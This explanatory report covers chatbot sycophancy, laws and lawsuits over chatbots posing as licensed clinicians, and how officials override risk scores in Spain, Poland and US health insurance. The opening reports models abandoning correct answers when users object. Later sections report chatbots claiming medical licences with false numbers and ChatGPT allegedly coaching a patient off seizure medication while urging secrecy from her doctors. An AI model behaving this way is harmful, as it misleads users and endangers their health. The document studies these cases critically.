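GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Across the 14 models, how often a model dropped its claim was not clearly related to its capability. GPT-5.2 also helped write the questions, which makes its result a little harder to compare with the rest.

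Neither a low nor a high rate of yielding is good in itself. A model that never yields cannot correct its own errors, but one that always yields ends up with whatever answer the user already had, so it cannot correct hers. If she was wrong, her mistake now appears to have expert support, and even if she was right, she has learned nothing new.

Suppose a model and its users disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 60 of them. The conversations end with 60 right answers if the model never changes its answer, and 40 if it always switches to the user's. If it keeps 54 of its 60 right answers and changes 32 of its 40 wrong ones, they end with 86.

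When a user objects and a model changes its answer, the change is a sign that the original answer was wrong only if the model is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. If a model always yields to objections, or never does, the user can predict its reply before objecting, so the reply gives her no evidence about who is right.

Alnasser and colleagues did not measure the gap between *p* and *q*. Their scripts contained no real evidence, and they used the same scripts whether the first answer was right or wrong. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so models that kept those answers were usually right to. A better test would plant wrong answers and give the model good evidence against some of them. The study also covers only one objection per conversation. An AI judge classified the replies, and it agreed with a human expert on what had happened to the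 claim in 71% of a sample.

Users may not notice that a model agrees too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot tended to endorse their actions rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. The experiment tested agreement in general, not backing down after an objection, but it gives reason to doubt that users will penalise a chatbot for backing down.

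### Laws against claimed credentials

Lawmakers have mostly acted against explicit claims. California law already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use terms implying that they could practise a health profession, but it explicitly covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). Assembly Bill 489, which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, extends these rules to AI.

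The final text of *Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025) makes the title rules enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its advertising or functionality. It also bans any term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can seek a court order to stop a violation.

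The law covers what a chatbot implies only if the implication comes from a term, letter or phrase and concerns a licence or a licensed human. A chatbot named "Dr Emily" could well break the law, but one that calls itself an AI and then recommends a dose in a doctor's tone probably would not.

It is also unclear how much the law changed. The Medical Board of California's staff took the view in its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) that existing law already prohibited the conduct in medicine. The board planned to have a code for tracking complaints in place by January 2026.

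Other states restrict the service itself. By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Such a ban can also cover chatbots that imply expertise without claiming it, but regulators then have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under older law for the unlawful practice of medicine. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) sets out the allegations. A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character described as a doctor of psychiatry. The character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. When the investigator asked whether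 it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

Character.AI says it tells users on its site that characters are not real and that their words "should be treated as fiction", according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026). That defence is stronger when a user invents a doctor for a story than when a user searches for psychiatry and finds a character offering an assessment.

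The problem extends beyond one company. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that chatbots on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter had chosen or created doctor characters and then prompted them, so the test shows that the chatbots will keep posing as doctors, but it does not measure how often ordinary users encounter this.

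### What a user who followed bad advice can claim

If the Pennsylvania board wins the order it is seeking, the company will have to stop the conduct, but the order will not compensate people who have already followed a character's advice. They also cannot appeal, because appeals and most statutory rights to human review apply to decisions, and no institution made one. Instead, they generally have to sue the company that built or offered the chatbot.

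Several people have sued OpenAI in California on this basis, and their allegations remain unproven. The plaintiffs rely mainly on product liability, arguing that the company designed ChatGPT defectively or failed to warn users of its dangers. In a case over a fatal overdose, the family also claims negligence and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Scott Winters, a pastor, says that for six weeks ChatGPT attributed his symptoms of a pulmonary embolism to something else. He makes eight claims, including one against OpenAI's chief executive personally, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

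The plaintiffs in both suits also invoke California's new rule on AI and medical licences. They may struggle with that claim because the statute gives enforcement to the licensing boards and does not mention suits by users. They would also need to show that ChatGPT implied that a licensed human was advising them, which is harder than showing that it sounded like an expert.

A design claim avoids that difficulty. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering her off her seizure medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family points to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules,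 the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm limit that users cannot override, but the guidance on regulated medical advice carries less weight. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for medication. OpenAI says that the model was an older one that has since been withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

Plaintiffs must also show that the advice caused the harm, and a company can argue that the user chose to follow it. Rosenthal acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. Plaintiffs may also lack evidence. Binghamton University researchers quoted by CBS News say that no record of harmful AI guidance exists outside the platform. Saving the conversation can therefore help a user who may want to bring a claim.

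Someone other than the person who relied on a chatbot's advice may sue over it. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence after a woman used ChatGPT to challenge a settlement she had reached with the company. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to answer for the cost of her reliance on it. The advice did not get the woman what she wanted either, as the court denied her motion.

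These lawsuits mostly concern deaths, serious illness or large legal bills. The tenant who missed her deadline has lost a grant, and suing a chatbot company over it would probably cost more than she could recover. Her better option is to ask the rent fund, which made a decision about her, to accept a late appeal. The outcome will depend on whether the fund's rules excuse an honest mistake about the deadline.

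## Officials who are allowed to overrule a risk score

In many public services, software assesses a person's risk, but an official can reject the score. How much this protects people depends on how often officials depart from the score and whether they do so in the right cases.

Spain has one of the largest systems of this kind. VioGén, which the interior ministry introduced in July 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. By January 2025 the police had used it to assist more than 831,500 women and carried out over 7.1 million assessments, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the order that sets out the system's current rules.

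### A score that officers can only raise

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes how the system worked before the 2025 reform. After a woman reported an attack, a police officer completed a form with 35 indicators covering the history of violence, the man's characteristics, her vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The software combined the answers, using weights that the ministry keeps secret, and assigned a risk level. That level determines which protective measures the police must take and how soon they must assess her again.

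The officer sees the level and can only raise it. Under the current order, the reason for raising it must be a sign of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect. The same order says that the officer makes the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it.

Spanish officials say the police accept the score about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation reposted by the AI Incident Database. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Martínez Cristóbal argues that such systems weaken officials' ability to decide.

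They may be right, but the 95% does not prove it, because it includes every case in which the officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. A 2016 evaluation that Martínez Garay reports suggests how many such cases there might be. It followed 407 women for three months and counted new reports against the same man in each case.

| Level assigned | New report | No new report |
|---|---|---|
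| Low, medium or high (196 women) | 17 | 179 |
| "Not appreciated", the lowest level (211 women) | 3 | 208 |

The system had placed 17 of the 20 women who reported again above the lowest level, along with 179 women who made no new report. An officer with perfect foresight would have raised three women from the lowest level, less than 1% of the sample, and would have wanted to lower as many as 179 others. So changing 5% of scores is not obviously too little. The comparison is rough because the study counted reports rather than attacks, police protection may have prevented some attacks, and some of the 17 may have needed a higher level than they got.

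The one-way rule reflects the ministry's choice to accept many false alarms so that few women in danger go without protection. Martínez Garay finds this reasonable for police measures, which hardly restrict the accused man's rights, but she warns against judges using the level automatically to restrict his liberty. In a conference poster, Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues calculate that judges would have to jail some 846 men to prevent each killing if they jailed every man flagged by a scale the ministry added in 2019 to warn of possible lethal violence. About 11,000 cases carried the warning in 2024. In an average year, partners or former partners kill about 16 women who had previously reported them, and the scale would pick out about 13 of these women at best.

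The public has worried more about scores that were too low. The New York Times found that in 98 killings examined by a judicial review, VioGén had scored 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. A scale can rank women correctly and still leave most of the eventual victims near the bottom if most women are there. Martínez Garay and colleagues point out that most women in the system are at the lower levels, and that in 2013–15 the share of cases ending in a killing rose from 0.01% at the bottom of the scale to 0.32% at the top.

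An officer's power to raise the risk level matters most for those women. Judging whether officers use it well requires knowing which women they moved up and what happened to them afterwards, but Martínez Garay complains that the ministry publishes too little data for outsiders to evaluate the system properly.

Officers also use discretion when they fill in the form, and override rates don't measure this. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every indicator calls for a judgement, however carefully the ministry's guide defines it. Officers must record, for example, whether a man is exaggeratedly jealous or has forced the woman to have sex, and they may differ on both. An officer who answers "no" where a colleague would answer "yes" may produce a lower risk level without overruling anything. Critics, or a ministry checking how consistently officers work, will miss this if they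 look only at what officers do after the score appears.

### What Spain changed in 2025

A new version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Its most visible change was to remove the risk level "not appreciated", which Eticas says covered 45% of cases. The ministry explained that the name did not suit a rating that was sometimes followed by serious attacks. The levels are now low, medium, high and extreme.

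The ministry relabelled nearly half of all cases, which changed far more results than officers do by overruling them. It is less clear how the women benefited. Previously, the police had to reassess a woman within 90 days if her risk was "not appreciated" and within 60 if it was low. The limit for low risk is now 60 days if court measures or penalties against the man are in force and 90 if they are not. Both old time limits therefore still apply within the new category, and a woman at low risk may now wait 30 days longer if no court measures or penalties are in force.

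Officers still cannot lower a risk level, but they can close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the court declined to order protection. Closing a case ends direct police monitoring, so officers do have some power to reduce protection, although the override rate does not include these closures.

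The new rules also require the police to tell each woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case, in a form that leaves a legal record. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed for its earlier audit knew their score. A woman who learns which indicators counted can notice if the officer misunderstood her or left something out. The police must reassess her when they obtain new information that could affect the risk, and a judge or prosecutor can also request a reassessment. A woman who has gone home with little protection can therefore get a low score reconsidered if she goes back to the authorities.

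Some women may be less likely to go back to the police. Women born abroad are over-represented at VioGén's lower levels, and the ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first one. Martínez Garay and colleagues suspect that they may suffer as many attacks but report fewer. They found that in 2015–2021, relative to population, partners or former partners killed about five times as many foreign-born women who had already made a report as Spanish-born women who had done so. The numbers are small (41 and 43 women), and killings may follow a different pattern from other violence, but the finding casts doubt on the ministry's explanation. An officer who sees only the score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

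### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

Spanish officers are only allowed to raise a score. Polish job-centre staff had no such restriction, yet they overruled the computer's result even less often than the Spanish officers did.

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor asked each person 24 questions, and a program used the answers to estimate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The profile determined what help the centre could offer. People in the first profile supposedly needed little more than job offers, those in the second could get most services, and those in the third, whom the program rated hardest to place, often got very little.

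The counsellor could replace the computed profile with another. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, reported that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Niklas later said the likely reasons were that counsellors lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the process was objective.

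A program that worked well could also explain such a low rate, though less plausibly in Poland than in Spain. Counsellors in Poland could change a profile in any direction, and 24 standard questions are unlikely to have placed 169 out of 170 people as well as a counsellor who had just met them could. Counsellors may also have got the profile they wanted by recording the answers differently, which would not have counted as a change.

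An unemployed person who disagreed with their profile had no proper way to appeal it. Poland's human rights commissioner successfully challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal held that the government could not use a mere regulation to decide which personal data the system collected, and profiling ended the following year. Because the case concerned the system's legal basis, nobody had to prove that a particular profile was wrong, but the ruling also did not help people who had already missed a training course because of their profile.

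### Why following the score is easier

Suppose a counsellor suspects that a computed profile is wrong. The program gave its answer before she recorded her own, so she has to decide whether to change an existing profile. Like the rent fund's caseworker, she has to write down her reasons only if she changes it. If the case later goes badly, an inquiry will find her name on the decision only if she made a change. If she followed the program, she can say that anyone would have done the same.

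Her incentives can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the profile is wrong. Let *B* be the blame she expects if she departs from a profile that was right, *b* the blame if she follows one that was wrong, and *w* the trouble of writing her reasons. Following costs her *p* × *b* on average, and departing costs her (1 − *p*) × *B* + *w*. If she considers only her own interests, she will depart only when

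*p* > (*B* + *w*) / (*B* + *b*).

If *B* is 10, *b* is 2 and *w* is 1, she needs to be about 92% sure that the program is wrong. If the blame were 10 either way, 55% would be enough. If she also had to write reasons when she followed the program, the work would be the same either way and the threshold would fall to 50%. Most counsellors also care about their clients, which lowers the threshold. Managers raise it when they tie staff targets to a forecast, as reportedly happened in American health insurance.

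Eticas recommends that police officers provide a justification with every VioGén score. On this analysis, the proposal is sound as long as officers must justify the scores they keep as well as those they raise. If they had to explain only the changes, they would have another reason not to change a score.

In Spain, the blame probably falls differently. An officer who raises a woman's level is being cautious, and few people will complain if no attack follows. Even so, officers usually don't raise levels. They may agree with the scores, but raising a level also creates work. When a woman moves from medium to high risk, the police must carry out later reassessments within seven days instead of 30, and they must provide every measure attached to the higher level. If the officers on the case can't provide them all, they have to tell their superiors and record the problem in the system.

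*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a caseworker who can depart from the standard recommendation only a limited number of times. Her best policy is to override it only if the gain in the present case is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

For example, suppose an official has two cases left and one override. In half of all cases the recommendation is right, so overriding it gains nothing. In a quarter, overriding would gain 2 units of welfare, and in the remaining quarter, 10. Saving the override for the last case would gain 3 units on average (a quarter of 2 plus a quarter of 10), so she should use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If the gain is 2, she knowingly leaves a wrong recommendation in place, and an auditor who looked only at that file might conclude that she had trusted the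 software too much.

The model also implies that raising the stakes of every case equally would not make her override more often. If all gains double, using an override today is worth twice as much, but so is saving it. How often she overrides depends on how the gains are distributed. If a few cases matter a great deal and the rest very little, she should wait for the important ones. Reminding staff how serious their work is may therefore affect overrides less than giving them more places or patrols to allocate.

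Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. When people moved out and freed places, departures from the usual assignment shifted towards the service with room. Departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, although staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers reconstructed the "usual assignment" statistically from the caseworkers' own past decisions, so the evidence concerns departures from a pattern and applies only by analogy to departures from a score shown to caseworkers.

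### What experiments and field studies found

Incentives and scarcity can keep override rates low even when officials don't have excessive faith in software, so that faith needs to be tested separately. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tried to test it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, a set of three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a fictional personnel decision about school teachers. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with a warning sign that contradicted the prediction.

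Three experiments, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants, did not find that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. These results count against the idea that officials defer to a prediction because a machine produced it. They do not show that participants used the predictions well, since people may rely too heavily on both experts and machines.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. An office with this habit could have an ordinary override rate while correcting errors for some groups and leaving them in place for others. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. The researchers suggest that they were more alert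 to it after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by relying on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, the habit can change, but the scandal's effect may also fade.

The best evidence that overrides can help comes from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff partly compensated for faulty scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), compared the hotline staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm, but the workers reduced it to 9%.

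Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, find this somewhat ironic, because the county had introduced the tool partly to reduce the workers' own biases. They also mention research by Kawakami and others in which the call screeners said they had been told little about how the tool worked. The screeners considered it unreliable and made a collective game of learning how it behaved. This could help explain why they were willing to overrule it. A narrower racial gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were more accurate. Proving that would require knowing which children were actually in danger, including those whose families nobody investigated.

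The same difficulty affects research on bail. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant misses his court date or commits a crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and used them to measure how well American bail judges do when they override an algorithm's recommendation.

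"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to use relevant information the algorithm lacked more often, and to react less strongly to striking events.

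The bail study conflicts less with the findings from Allegheny County than it may seem to. The hotline staff who caught wrong scores were using a malfunctioning tool and had the underlying records in front of them. The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended. Noticing that a score does not fit the file is easier than predicting better than a good model does, so someone may be able to do the first but not the second.

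### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have relied on officials' power to overrule software without checking whether that power works as a safeguard. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and policies, including the proposed EU AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that humans must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

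Green thinks each approach fails. An agency can escape the first by having an employee approve every output. The second works only if people know when to depart from an algorithm, and in most of the studies he cites they do not. London police officers, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States have done the opposite, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They have also often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and Green argues that its usual components either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

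His second claim is that oversight does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion over how to use them. Allegheny County said that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", given its workers' willingness to use their own judgement. The company behind COMPAS, the score in the Wisconsin case, acknowledges that the score can be wrong and says that staff should be encouraged to override it. In each case the official's power to disagree becomes an argument for using the software, and blame for the software's mistakes can shift to the employee who failed to correct them.

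Green's argument is a strong reason not to treat officials' formal power to overrule a score as proof that people are protected. Poland's counsellors had that power and used it in about one case in 170. But the argument is not a reason to take the power away. Allegheny County's confidence in its workers was partly justified, and Green acknowledges that they caught many of the algorithm's errors. Without the power to depart from the score, they would have had to act on faulty scores too.

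Calling an override "detrimental" can also conflate a factual mistake with a disagreement about values. When judges detain people whom an algorithm would release, they may be predicting badly, or they may be less willing than the algorithm's designers to risk a crime. Accuracy figures cannot settle that difference in values, though a legislature could.

Green would still allow governments to use algorithms with human oversight, but agencies would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. This rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, but evidence about how a particular group of officials will use a particular score is hard to obtain before they start using it. Results from elsewhere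 may not carry over, as the contrast between hotline workers and bail judges suggests. A limited trial, with approval that lapses unless the results are good, would probably serve his purpose better than a single decision in advance.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Lange's exception for new evidence also describes the overrides most likely to help. For this reason, the Spanish rule is sensible in letting an officer raise a level because of signs that the form does not reflect. Suppose a woman's former husband has threatened her, and the officer has recorded the threat on the form. If the officer then raises her level because the threat alarms him, he counts it twice. But if he has also learned that the former husband has just rented a flat opposite hers, which the form has no place for, raising her level adds information that the score lacks.

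How much information the officer needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the 2016 evaluation, three of the 211 women at the lowest level, or 1.4%, made a new report within three months. Suppose extra protection would have prevented the attack in each case. Raising the level of a woman chosen at random from this group would then be worthwhile only if preventing one attack justified protecting about 70 women. If the officer knows something that makes an attack ten times as likely, the number falls to about seven. He can then be right to raise the level even if he expects that about six out of seven such women would not have been attacked. Jailing a man on the same evidence would be much harder to justify, because a mistake would do far more harm.

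A judge who has just seen a released defendant commit a serious crime may start detaining people he would have released a month earlier, even though their cases are no different. A vivid event like this can feel like new information when it isn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang associate this sort of overreaction with the less successful judges, and officials are unlikely to recognise it in themselves. Stereotypes are similarly hard to notice, since the person applying them usually believes he is using experience.

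An official's confidence is a poor guide to whether an override was good, so the office has to look at what happened afterwards. Among women who received the same automatic risk level, the Spanish ministry could compare those whose level officers raised with those whose level officers left unchanged. If the first group suffered more attacks despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed a real danger. Fewer attacks would be harder to interpret, because the protection might have worked or the danger might never have existed.

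The ministry could learn more by asking officers, in a random sample of cases, to record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the system's score. This would show how often they disagreed with the score in either direction, including when they thought it was too high but the rules prevented them from saying so.

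## A length-of-stay prediction in American health insurance

Polish counsellors may have feared their supervisors' reaction if they departed from a computed profile. Managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care for health insurers, reportedly went further and gave staff a numerical target for staying close to a program's forecasts. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Patients and their families have sued naviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth Group, claiming that the program in effect determines when the insurer stops paying. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right.

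The patients had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, and under Medicare Advantage a private insurer provides the benefits with public money. A *skilled nursing facility* is a nursing home that provides nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The insurer must pay for one only while the patient needs such care daily and cannot practically get it elsewhere.

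### How nH Predict makes a forecast

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described the program in a March 2023 article, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The program uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of about six million past patients. It produces a six-page report that estimates the patient's mobility, mental capacity, care needs and length of stay, and gives a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted a stay of 16.6 days.

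Insurers had a legitimate reason to want such a tool. STAT reported that nursing homes had for decades made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never received. Many experts think these patients often do better at home. A forecast can also give a family time to arrange home care or safety equipment, the use UnitedHealth emphasises.

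But an insurer can't determine from a typical length of stay when a particular patient is ready to leave. Suppose the program finds 1,000 past patients very similar to Walter, half of whom left by day 17 and half of whom stayed longer. If those who stayed longer needed the care, an insurer that stopped paying for every such patient on day 17 would be wrong about half of them, even if the program had estimated the midpoint perfectly.

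The forecasts are also hard to test. When STAT reported on the program, naviHealth had published no study of how well it worked. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones is not a reliable test if payment follows the prediction. For example, suppose 100 patients each get a prediction of 17 days, but 40 of them need 25. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, 30 of those 40 might go home because they cannot afford to stay. Ninety of the 100 stays would then match the prediction, although it was wrong for 40 patients. If those stays enter the database, the program will treat 17 days as normal for the next patient. Outsiders do not know whether naviHealth corrects for this.

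### From a predicted date to the end of coverage

UnitedHealth Group described its process in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient through the stay. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility, but they can set a different date if their clinical judgement suggests one. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

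Records that STAT obtained in Walter's case are hard to reconcile with this account. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month show that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

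The records do not prove that UnitedHealth's account is false. Walter had a different insurer, which stopped paying for her stay in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. UnitedHealth says in its filing that medical directors have "never" relied on the program to deny *prior authorization*, which is an insurer's approval before a patient is admitted, but for decisions to end a stay, like Walter's, it describes only current practice. A doctor can also mention an estimate while basing the decision on the medical notes. A federal judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed Walter thousands of dollars, but the ruling did not settle how much the forecast had influenced the doctor.

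The evidence for the staff target comes from journalists. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, naviHealth's internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites STAT for the same target and alleges that naviHealth disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the forecasts. No court has made a finding on either point.

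One per cent of a 16.6-day forecast is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average across many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with an average forecast of 17 days. Their forecasts total 850 days, and the target allows 8.5 more. One patient who needs ten extra days would put her over the limit unless another patient left early. Even if she is sure the forecast is wrong for this patient, she may hesitate to approve the extra days, because the target means she can expect more blame for departing from the forecast.

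David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that reviews such denials, told STAT that companies call the algorithm suggestive but it "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule". This is a good description of an output that is binding in practice, but Lipschutz sees the cases that patients dispute, not the stays that insurers extend without argument. The same selection problem is clearer in the lawsuit. A Wisconsin lawyer told STAT that her Medicare Advantage clients rarely stayed more than 14 days before payment denials began, and the complaint presents this as a statement about patients in general.

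Patients may not know there was a forecast to dispute. The same lawyer said she often found the program's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth told STAT that it routinely shares the findings, though not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

### How Gene Lokken appealed, lost and paid

Gene Lokken, the first plaintiff named in the lawsuit, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, he entered a nursing home as a hospice patient, weak and in constant pain, but began to improve after about a month. On 24 June his orthopaedic doctor removed a splint and allowed him to start physical therapy.

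UnitedHealth paid for Lokken's care from 1 July and stopped on about 20 July, writing that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". He had received about two and a half weeks of therapy, and his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. The family appealed at once. On about 1 August the company rejected the appeal on the grounds that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. The family lost further appeals. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month, roughly $150,000 in total, until he died in the nursing home on 17 July 2023. According to the complaint, one of his appeals was still pending when he died.

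These are the plaintiffs' allegations. Their account of Lokken's stay does not include the discharge date that nH Predict forecast, so a reader cannot check whether payment stopped near that date. A rejected appeal also does not prove that he could safely have gone home. The documents that UnitedHealth must now hand over may show what the forecast was and who looked at it.

Paying kept Lokken in care while he disputed the decision, and a family that pays can sometimes recover the money. Dolores Millam, another UnitedHealth patient in Wisconsin, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, STAT reported, and the company stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted end date. Her daughter kept her in the nursing home, lost two appeals and ran up a bill of almost $40,000. A judge then ordered the company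 to pay in full, partly because Millam had still been "a safety risk". Her family could bear the cost until the ruling, and an agency took on the case.

Patients who go home after a denial have less to recover on appeal, because an appeal can restore their coverage but not the care they missed. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, left hospital in November 2023 after heart surgery because UnitedHealth had refused to approve further inpatient care. She won her appeal the next day, but because she had already left hospital, she needed a new referral and did not enter the nursing home for another four days. The complaint alleges that her condition had worsened by then.

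Glennette Kell's case shows how one denial can deter a later claim. In September 2023 an outside reviewer reversed UnitedHealth's decision to end her coverage, but the company had sent a second denial the day before. She lost a later appeal and paid about $10,000. When she had another operation that November, her doctor again referred her to a nursing home. According to the complaint, she went home instead because she expected more denials. Her decision would not appear in any insurer's statistics as a request, a denial or an appeal.

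### What the lawsuit has and has not settled

The families filed Lokken v. UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the families say the company broke that promise by using nH Predict instead.

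The surviving claims therefore depend on who made the decision, and only indirectly on whether it was right. If a doctor read Lokken's file and wrongly concluded that he could go home, UnitedHealth may have kept its promise. But if the program made the decision and a doctor merely signed it, the company may have broken its promise even to patients who no longer needed the care. Similarly, the authority of the jury's verdict in Estlund's example depends on a proper trial.

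The court made its most important ruling of 2026 on 9 March, when a magistrate judge decided which documents the families could see. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth must produce:

- documents on how the company developed and used nH Predict, including whether it designed the program to supplant doctors' decisions;
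- its policies on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it began using the program;
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care;
- documents on the savings it expected on such care when it bought naviHealth;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on the program.

The staff records may be the most revealing, because they should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to employees who missed it. The families did not get the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, which the judge thought irrelevant to a contract claim. That makes sense if the only question is how staff used the forecasts, but it means the case may end without an outside test of the forecasts' accuracy.

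The order leaves the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. It cites an official finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the contractor, its staff and the program at the same time, the increase does not show how much the program contributed.

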